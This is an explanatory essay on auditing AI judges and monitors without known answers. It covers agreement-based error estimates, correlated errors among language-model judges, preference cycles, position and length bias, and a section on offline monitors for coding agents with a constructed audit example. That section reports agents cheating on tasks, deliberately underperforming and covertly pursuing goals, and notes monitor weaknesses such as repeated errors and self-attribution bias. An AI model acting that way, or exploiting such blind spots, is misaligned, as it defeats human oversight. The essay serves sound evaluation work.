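The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 studied how to rate doctors' reviews of patient files. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's error rates as if that guess were correct, then uses those rates to give the more reliable judges more weight and improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. The method assumes that, among cases with the same right answer, judges make mistakes independently of one another.

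Platanios and colleagues proposed a method in 2014 that is easier to follow by hand. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and have error rates e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁₂ is how often both are wrong, their rate of agreement is

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If their errors are independent, e₁₂ is simply e₁ × e₂, so

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂.

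This has two unknowns, so two judges are not enough. Three judges give three rates of agreement and three unknown error rates. The equations are easier to solve in the form

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

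(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Substituting this into the other equations gives error rates of 20 per cent for judge 2 and 30 per cent for judge 3.

The equations have a second solution, in which 1 − 2e₁ is −0.8 and the error rates are 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Three judges who are usually wrong can agree with one another as often as three who are usually right, so the auditor has to assume which kind they are. Auditors usually assume that most judges do better than chance.

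The arithmetic graders show how badly this can go. Gemini Pro and Mistral agreed on 82 per cent of the solutions, while GPT-4-Turbo agreed with Gemini Pro on 22 per cent and with Mistral on 26 per cent. Solving the equations gives these error rates:

| Grader | First solution | Second solution | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 7% | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral | 13% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83% | 17% | 17% |

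An auditor who assumed that most of the graders beat chance would choose the first solution, which ranks them in almost exactly the reverse of their true order. A majority vote would have failed for the same reason, getting only 30 per cent of the graded solutions right. Even GPT-4-Turbo, with an error rate of 17 per cent, did slightly worse than a grader that reported a mistake every time, which would have been wrong on 16 per cent.

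The second solution is much closer, but it still overstates the first two graders' error rates by 12 to 14 points. Corrada-Emmanuel explains why this happens even when judges make their mistakes separately. Suppose half the cases are a and half are b, and each judge is wrong on 40 per cent of the a's but never on the b's, for an overall error rate of 20 per cent. If the errors on the a's are independent, two judges are both wrong on 16 per cent of the a's, which is 8 per cent of all cases. The formula predicts 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The extra agreement makes the judges look more accurate than they are, so the formula estimates that each is wrong only 14 per cent of the time.

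The formula requires errors to be independent across all the cases together, which is unlikely if cases with one label are harder to judge than cases with the other. This is a fairer criticism than calling the formula incorrect, as Corrada-Emmanuel does.

His own method needs independence only within each label. It uses all eight ways three judges can vote on a two-label case, rather than just the three rates of agreement. On the arithmetic solutions, it estimated that the graders caught 8, 13 and 93 per cent of the mistakes; the true figures were 9, 11 and 89. These estimates are considerably better, but the method also produces two solutions, and the documentation uses the answers to pick the right one.

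The method estimated that Mistral accepted 103.6 per cent of the correct solutions. Corrada-Emmanuel regards such impossible results as an advantage, because they show that the judges' errors were not fully independent. In one of his tests, with 1,000 items from a standard set of census records, two of the classifiers made such similar errors that the equation had no real solution.

This warning isn't reliable, though. In another test on the same kind of records, the method estimated that 211 items had label a when the true number was 400, which is a bad estimate but not an impossible one. Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a stricter check: the result should contain no irrational numbers, since accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction. But even his most successful test on realistic data and his successful test on artificial data failed this check. Errors are almost never exactly independent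 on a finite test, so the check will raise an alarm nearly every time.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the assumption of independence on nine more recent language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli used their majority verdict as the answer key.

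If the judges' errors had been independent, with their accuracy on easy and hard items unchanged, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was actually right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge.

To measure how much the errors overlapped, Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same items. The average was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

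effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

With nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last row shows the number of effective votes.

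| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the main test, and helped on only one of the other three. It gives more weight to judges that agree with the consensus, which is a mistake when the consensus comes from shared errors. The best single judge did better on three of the four tests, but an auditor can't know which judge is best without the correct answers.

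Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most similar pair in the main test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven had 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and also reduced the nine judges' effective votes to 1.9.

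Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If the human majority was wrong about an item, nine judges who got it right would all be marked wrong. Kohli also chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators, so many items were ambiguous. But the judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has more definite answers, gave the lowest figure in the table. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

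Correlation on this scale can make error estimates based on agreement much too low. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Any two judges are both wrong on about 17 per cent of questions, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent. They agree 74 per cent of the time, so Platanios and colleagues' formula gives each an error rate of only 15 per cent. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the formula would give an error rate of zero.

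A no-knowledge alarm doesn't have this weakness, because it makes no assumption about how errors are related. Shared errors make the alarm less likely to sound, but when it does sound, the proof is still valid. The alarm will miss many bad judges, but an agreement formula may give the auditor a precise and badly wrong figure for each of them.

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 22 of the 51, the judges were split between the two wrong answers, so an auditor could at least have seen that they disagreed. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

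Disagreement was still a useful guide to the errors. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 91 per cent. On the 681 items where at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63 per cent of the time. A reviewer who checked all 681 would have found about 250 of the majority's 280 errors, or 90 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from checking the same number of items at random. The remaining 29 errors were all in unanimous verdicts, so finding any of them would require checking some of those too.

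## Preference cycles and repeated verdicts in AI judges

Developers who use an AI judge to rank answers often have it compare them two at a time. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and a program turns the 28 verdicts into a ranking, for instance by counting each answer's wins. If there is a right ranking, correct verdicts have to fit it, even if nobody knows what it is. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a cycle. No ranking fits a cycle, so at least one of the three verdicts is wrong.

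### How often errors produce a cycle

Verdicts on three pairs can combine in eight ways. Six of these match the possible rankings of three answers, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flips a coin for every pair therefore produces cycles in 25 per cent of triples.

Now suppose that the true ranking is A, B, C, and that the judge gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It can produce a cycle in two ways. It can get only A and C the wrong way round, which has probability e(1 − e)². Or it can get both A–B and B–C wrong but A–C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these come to

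e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A judge that is wrong 10 per cent of the time produces cycles in 9 per cent of triples, and so does a judge that is wrong 90 per cent of the time. A judge that is always wrong never produces a cycle, because it ranks everything in reverse order.

Most errors don't cause a cycle. A judge with a 5 per cent error rate makes at least one mistake in 14.3 per cent of triples, but it produces a cycle in only 4.75 per cent. If the correct ranking is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to prefer B to A, its verdicts fit the ranking B, A, C. A single mistake creates a cycle only when the judge prefers the worst answer to the best, which is less likely than confusing neighbours. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 per cent of neighbouring pairs but only 2 per cent of best-against-worst pairs. Its average error rate is 14 per cent, but only 5.2 per cent of triples are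 cycles. Applying the formula to the cycle rate would give an estimated error rate of 5.5 per cent.

An auditor doesn't have to inspect every triple to count the cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith that needs only each answer's number of wins, w. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. With n answers,

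cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

The number of cycles is also limited to at most 20 of the 56 triples that eight answers form, and at most 8 of the 20 triples that six answers form.

### Four judges on SummEval

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that people have scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For 30 articles with eight summaries each, they had four language models compare every pair three times on each criterion.

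Their violation rate is the number of cycles divided by all 56 triples for an article, so it is directly comparable with e(1 − e). *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions, but these are not directly comparable because they exclude triples in which one answer has already won twice, which can't form a cycle. A coin-flipping judge would score at least 33 per cent on that definition, instead of 25.

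Gupta and Kumar's average cycle rates ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 per cent across judges and criteria. For some judges, a few articles accounted for many of the cycles. On coherence, Mistral Small produced no cycles for half the articles but 17 for one article. Those 17 were about a quarter of its total and more than the 14 that coin-flipping would produce on average. The paper's text gives a median of zero cycles per article for every judge, but its table lists 1.8 per cent, or one cycle, for two of the four judges.

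The table shows the results for coherence. The third column gives the error rate e obtained from e(1 − e). The last column compares each judge's overall ranking of the eight summarising systems with the human ranking.

| Judge | Triples that are cycles | Error rate if errors are independent | Pairs of systems ranked the opposite way from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 6 of 28 (21%) |
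| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 2.3% | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 13 of 28 (46%) |

If the judges made independent errors at these low rates, combining results from 30 articles would cancel out most of the errors, and the overall rankings would be nearly perfect. Instead, Mistral Small's ranking was hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the human scores, which average only three annotators, or from systems of almost equal quality. But the same human ranking was the reference for all four judges, so this can't easily explain why Mistral did so much worse than GPT-4o mini. Mistral's verdicts are mostly consistent with one another, but the ranking they imply differs from the human one. Its low cycle rate is therefore poor evidence of a low error rate, and most of its errors are probably systematic.

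Gupta and Kumar also tried repairing the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, the repair brought Llama's ranking one pair closer to the human ranking and moved GPT-4o mini's one pair further away. The other two rankings did not change. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise and not a sign of systematic bias. That is a fair description of the cycles, but the repair can only correct errors that are part of a cycle, so it would not help a judge with a strong and consistent bias either.

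### A judge that always prefers the longer answer

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The same is true of any judge that in effect scores each answer independently and prefers the higher score, whatever the score measures.

Real AI judges tend to prefer longer summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Longer summaries may sometimes have been better, but when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won only 57 per cent.

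The judges then compared each pair of these length-controlled summaries in both orders. Swapping two summaries can't change which is better, so a judge that changes its choice is wrong at least once, unless the two are equally good. Between 24 and 53 per cent of choices changed, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight settings, the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

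Counting cycles can also fail to reveal position bias. If the program always shows A before B, B before C and A before C, a judge that always picks the first answer ranks them A, B, C, with no cycle. Zarei and colleagues avoided this by counting cycles only in triples where the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7 per cent of those triples were cycles, and in half the settings none were. But reporting the cycle rate alone would have made a badly biased judge look almost perfectly consistent. In the worst setting, only 117 of 800 triples qualified, because position had affected at least one verdict in each of the others.

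Allowing the judges to answer "equal" and having them analyse each summary first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. Much of this reduction came from judges calling the summaries equal both times, which they did for 51 to 67 per cent of pairs. They chose the same winner both times for only 9 to 29 per cent. A judge that called every pair equal would pass both the swap test and the cycle test, so an auditor also needs to know how often the judge picks a winner.

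### Do consistent judges agree with people?

Several researchers have used consistency to decide which judges to trust. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combined the verdicts of eight small open-weight models without using any human labels. Their method gives each answer a strength s and each judge a reliability r. The probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

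1 / (1 + exp(−r(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

If r is near zero, the judge's verdicts are nearly random. If r is large, even a small difference in strength produces a confident verdict. The software fits the strengths and each judge's reliability r to all the verdicts at once, so judges with a higher r have more influence on the final ranking.

The learned reliability had a correlation with the share of triples without a cycle of 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on a set of chat replies. But both measures come from the same verdicts, and neither uses human judgement. The learned reliability was less closely correlated with how often each judge agreed with people, at 0.72 and 0.67. With only eight judges, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two correlations run from about 0.04 to 0.95 and from −0.06 to 0.94. One of the eight, Llama 3.2 3B, was close to random on two of SummEval's four criteria, and a single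 judge like that, with many cycles and little accuracy, can produce much of the correlation.

Weighting the judges by reliability also improved the final rankings only slightly, raising the rank correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505 on SummEval and from 0.585 to 0.599 on the chat replies. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently favour longer answers, the combined ranking may favour them too.

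Qian and colleagues report that an average of 44 per cent of triples were cycles when the judges rated how engaging the chat replies were. This is above the possible maximum, since each conversation had six replies and at most 8 of their 20 triples, or 40 per cent, can be cycles. The researchers may have counted cycles before reconciling the verdicts from the two presentation orders, which would let one triple count twice.

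In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in favour of consistency. They gave thirteen models 650 questions with six answers each, then measured how often swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict and how many verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking. Judges that did better on these measures also tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89.

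General ability may explain much of this, as it may for forecasters. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found that a model's consistency as a judge correlates at 0.91 with its own Elo score, a rating of how often people prefer its answers to other models'. Consistency could therefore help an auditor tell strong models from weak ones and still not show which of two strong models is the better judge.

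Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a weaker link between consistency and accuracy. They had six models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to read and 200 student essays by quality, then compared these rankings with human ones. Every judge had a pure-cycle rate of 0.0 per cent, but their correlations with the human rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. A broader measure of inconsistent triples, which includes ties, had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, but this was not statistically significant across the twelve results.

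On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B changed its choice on 78 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed, nearly always because it picked the first text both times. GPT-5.4 nano changed its choice on 22 per cent. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the human one, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. When a choice changes with the order, the two verdicts cancel out, as in a tie. Gemma also changed its choice less often on pairs that were far apart in quality, which matter most for the overall ranking.

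Consistency on those far-apart pairs predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.90, but Brocai and Becker needed the human ranking to identify the pairs. An auditor without a human ranking could create such pairs, for example by damaging good answers, and then check that the judge prefers the original in both orders.

### When a cycle is not a mistake

So far this section has assumed that one true ranking exists. When "better" depends on several criteria, there may be none. Suppose three answers rank as follows:

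| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even if it assesses every criterion correctly and applies its rule correctly each time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. The ban on cycles is therefore a soft constraint for a judge asked only which answer is better.

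*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that many cycles arise because a model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items, with the wording and order varied. In nearly every case, a statistical test ruled out a single ranking plus random noise as the explanation. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

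This explanation doesn't account for every cycle. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Those questions have one true ranking, so every cycle contains an error, and the models were inconsistent on these questions too. By the researchers' method, describing OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings for the cities, but only 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. A mixture of rankings can therefore reflect different errors as well as different reasonable values.

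An auditor can make the constraint stricter by naming a single criterion, as Gupta and Kumar did with coherence, although even that may have several aspects. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own marking guide for each question before comparing the answers. This reduced verdict changes after a swap by 16 per cent and their measure of impossible rankings by 11 per cent, so shifting criteria probably explain some, but not most, of the inconsistency.

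Ties cause a similar problem. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. All three verdicts are reasonable if the small differences add up to a noticeable one. This pattern accounted for 3.6 to 29.3 per cent of triples in Brocai and Becker's tests, which produced no pure cycles. Feng and colleagues' measure counts the pattern as a violation, which treats a soft constraint as a hard one.

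A cycle can matter even when no verdict in it is mistaken. Pokharel and colleagues studied language models that rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. If three households form a cycle, their places in the queue depend on how the program happens to break it. Pokharel and colleagues regard this as unfair in itself, but note that their measures can't detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

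### The same verdict every time

Auditors can also test a judge by asking it the same question again. Pokharel and colleagues point out that this test is separate from counting cycles. A program that shuffles the candidates into a ranking and bases its verdicts on that ranking never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes with every run. In their tests, a Llama model had the fewest cycles and a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings.

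A judge can also be very stable for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements for invented employees against lists of requirements. Each model checked each text 90 times, at the setting that minimizes variation in its output. On average, more than 99 per cent of the verdicts on a requirement agreed.

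The judges' reasons were much less stable than their verdicts. For example, reviews were limited to 200 words, and a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. On average, a judge's most common count appeared in only 19 per cent of runs. At most one count can be right, so the reasons violate a hard constraint that the verdicts satisfy. The verdict may still be correct, since both counts are under the limit, but the judge evidently didn't reach it by counting reliably. Shergadwala did not measure accuracy, but recommends counting words with ordinary code, which gets the count right every time.

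Reasons that change between runs are weaker evidence of error when the judge is assessing style. When judges decided whether a career statement was "action-oriented", their most common reason appeared in 35 per cent of runs. But one run might cite the word "transform" and another "lead", and both could be good examples of action-oriented language.

### Errors that models repeat

Running a judge repeatedly on the same case exposes only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 10 per cent of cases, guesses at random between two verdicts on another 10 per cent, and is always right on the rest. A single run has errors in about 15 per cent of cases. Running the judge five times exposes about 94 per cent of the cases where it guesses, because five random guesses rarely all agree. It exposes none of the cases where the judge is always wrong, which account for about two-thirds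 of the errors in a single run.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer to science and trivia questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve. However, all nine models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

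The researchers then tested a common detector that treats an answer as suspicious if repeated samples differ in meaning. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 82 to 92 per cent on errors that varied between samples, but only 36 to 54 per cent on self-consistent errors. Scores below 50 per cent are possible because right answers sometimes varied between samples, while self-consistent errors by definition did not.

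A different model is more likely to expose these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The nine judges in the previous section shared many more of their mistakes, perhaps because they chose from only two or three labels, while a trivia question has many possible wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They trained one classifier on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer and another on the activity of a second model reading that answer, then combined their scores. On self-consistent errors, the first classifier alone had a detection score of 75 to 86 per cent, and the combined detector scored 81 to 93 per cent. The classifiers need training answers already marked right or wrong, but these can come from a different subject. Combined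 detectors trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, still scored 79 to 88 per cent.

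## A worked audit of a monitor for coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the two companies check whether an agent has misused the access it has been given for this work. After the agent has acted, a separate model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers to examine.

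Both companies test this monitoring by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of an agent doing something harmful, and counting how many the monitor flags. GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

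Most of these monitors are general-purpose language models with detailed instructions. In *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), Apollo Research describes its standard prompt, which has about 281 lines in 15 parts, including definitions and examples. Developers can also tune the instructions on synthetic sessions. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues did this in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) for monitors that look for agents covertly pursuing their own goals.

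In its July 2026 comparison of 16 models, Apollo Research used 2,904 coding sessions with planted failures of five kinds: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and other security problems. Apollo told each monitor which kind to look for, but not what it had planted or how severe the failure was meant to be. It then compared the monitors' scores, from 1 to 10, with its reference labels using rank correlation, which measures how well a monitor orders the sessions, and mean absolute error, which measures how many points its scores are off on average.

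Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 at less than half the price, and its scores were off by about one point on average. Averaging the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85 points. Averaging repeated scores from one model helped much less, because it cancels the model's random noise but not its consistent biases. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, so the study gives little evidence about how monitors handle catastrophes.

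METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested monitors on a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. When set to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of runs in which the agent had cheated on its task or deliberately underperformed. METR expects about 6 per cent of the labels used to score the monitors to be wrong in one part of the collection. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) calls the lack of fully verifiable labels a central challenge in evaluating such monitors.

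### The nearest published audits

All of these tests score verdicts against labels. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a global consistency audit of a coding-agent monitor, in which an auditor checks the verdicts on a whole log against one another.

The closest study is probably *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which audits a program that labels each action a coding agent takes. Six language models labelled 500 actions without seeing the program's answers, and a label counted as the reference if at least five models agreed. The program matched the reference on 86 per cent of actions for one of the main attributes, the order of operations. But the audit checked each action separately and did not test conclusions about whole sessions.

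Other studies test consistency more narrowly. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) rewords problems and reorders their facts to see whether an agent's answer changes, but it tests agents rather than their monitors. Jin and Chen compared each code reviewer's verdict only with the reason it gave. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested monitors by showing them the same action in different settings, and their results help to interpret some of the violations below.

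The following audit is therefore a constructed example, and its log and figures are invented.

### Six verdicts and four contradictions

Three coding agents, A, B and C, work overnight on a company's systems. At 02:14 each sends one command to the customer database, and one of the commands deletes a table. The monitor reads the records separately and answers yes-or-no questions about them.

| Verdict | Record | Question | Answer |
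|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's command, in A's own log | Did it delete the table? | No |
| 2 | The same command, in the server's log | Did it delete the table? | Yes |
| 3 | A's whole session | Did A delete the table? | No |
| 4 | One of C's earlier commands | Did it expose a password? | Yes |
| 5 | C's whole session | Did C expose a password? | No |
| 6 | B's command at 02:14 | Did it delete the table? | Yes |

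The auditor applies three constraints. The same action logged twice must get the same verdict, but verdicts 1 and 2 differ. A session that contains a flagged harm must also be flagged, so verdict 2 conflicts with verdict 3, and verdict 4 with verdict 5. A deletion can have only one author, so verdict 2 also conflicts with verdict 6.

At least two verdicts must be wrong, because the pairs {1,2} and {4,5} each contain an error and have no verdict in common. In a longer log, any set of violated pairs that don't overlap likewise gives a minimum number of errors, one for each pair. Two errors are enough to explain all the violations here, for example if verdicts 2 and 5 are wrong.

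| Who deleted the table | Wrong verdicts about the deletion | Fewest errors in all six |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 and 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 and 6 | 3 |

Verdict 2 is the most likely to be wrong because it appears in three of the four violated pairs. If the three agents were equally likely to have deleted the table, and each verdict independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, then the probability that verdict 2 is wrong, given these violations, is 99.7 per cent.

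This figure depends heavily on the verdicts' errors being independent. Verdicts 1 and 3 both rely on A's own log, so one misreading could explain both. If they are always right or wrong together, the probability that verdict 2 is wrong falls to 95 per cent. If the monitor also tends to excuse A, and would miss the deletion in A's own log 40 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 71 per cent. The auditor should therefore read A's command before overruling verdict 2. The command shows whether A deleted the table, which settles three of the four violations.

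The constraints also need checking. The two copies of A's command must contain the same information, because a copy that leaves out the user's permission could reasonably get a different verdict. The one-author rule would not hold if A had told B to run the command and the monitor counted both as responsible.

### Scores that add up to too much

If the monitor gives probabilities, the audit can also test it for miscalibration. Suppose that in another incident four agents had access to a deleted folder, and the records prove that exactly one of them deleted it. The monitor gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

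The correct answers are 1 for the culprit and 0 for the others, which add up to 1. So the scores are too high by 0.8 in total, or 0.2 on average, whoever the culprit is. No single score can account for the whole excess, because even if the largest were cut to zero, the other three would still add up to 1.2.

One incident could be a fluke, but an average total of 1.8 over a hundred such incidents would show that the monitor is miscalibrated. Average totals showed that the commercial model Jev was miscalibrated.

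The size of the error doesn't determine how to correct it. Subtracting 0.2 from each score gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while dividing each by 1.8 gives about 0.33, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.17. Both sets of corrected scores add up to 1 and keep the agents in the same order. But if the company investigates every agent with a score of at least 0.35, it would investigate three agents on the original scores, one after subtracting and none after dividing. To choose between the corrections, the auditor needs some incidents in which the company knows which agent was responsible.

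Severity scores don't have to add up to anything, so this test doesn't work on a scale like Apollo's. An auditor can still compare two monitors. In one of Apollo Research's sessions, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the session 1 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored it 8. These scores are 7 points apart, so at least one must be off by 3.5 points or more, whatever the right score is. The reference score was 2, so GPT-5.4 Nano was off by 6. Two monitors biased in the same direction would show a much smaller gap, or none.

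### A thousand duplicate pairs

Checking duplicates is the easiest part of the audit to scale, because software can copy any number of records and have the monitor judge them again. But the number of disagreements is a poor guide to the monitor's error rate.

Let e be the probability that a verdict is wrong, and let r be the correlation between the errors on two copies of the same record. The probability that both verdicts are wrong is e² + re(1 − e). A pair of yes-or-no verdicts disagrees when exactly one of them is wrong, so

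disagreement = 2[e − e² − re(1 − e)] = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r).

If r is 0, the errors are independent and the pairs disagree as often as the error rate allows. If r is 1, the monitor repeats every mistake and the pairs never disagree. The table compares two monitors on 1,000 duplicate pairs.

| | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 5% | 20% |
| Correlation of errors, r | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pairs that disagree | 95 | 32 |
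| Pairs with both verdicts wrong | 2.5 | 184 |
| Wrong verdicts out of 2,000 | 100 | 400 |

Monitor Y makes four times as many errors as Monitor X but has only a third as many disagreements. Testing more pairs wouldn't correct the ranking, because a gap of 95 to 32 is far too large to be chance. An auditor who ranked the two monitors by this test would confidently choose the wrong one. The disagreements still prove that X made at least 95 errors and Y at least 32, but that minimum is close to the actual number of errors for X and far below it for Y.

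High correlations are realistic for current models. Apollo found that larger and newer monitors vary less when they rescore the same session. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that choose which software tool to call. In one dataset, five samples from the same agent all agreed on about 95 per cent of the problems, so comparing the samples could not show which answers were wrong. On these problems, the probability that a second model assigned to the agent's choice was higher for a correct choice than for an incorrect one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

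A monitor's errors can also fall mostly in one direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a jury of language models assessed other models' analyses of security flaws. Although the jury could see the reference answer, it marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. With a stricter marking guide, it made the opposite error and marked almost no analyses as correct. Under either standard, the jury would probably repeat most of its mistakes if it assessed copies of the same analyses.

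The auditor can make the test more sensitive by changing something in the copy that shouldn't matter, such as the order of unrelated facts, in the hope that the monitor won't make the same mistake twice. It is also worth changing the setting in which the monitor sees the action. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate actions that appeared either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier message. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and as 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own.

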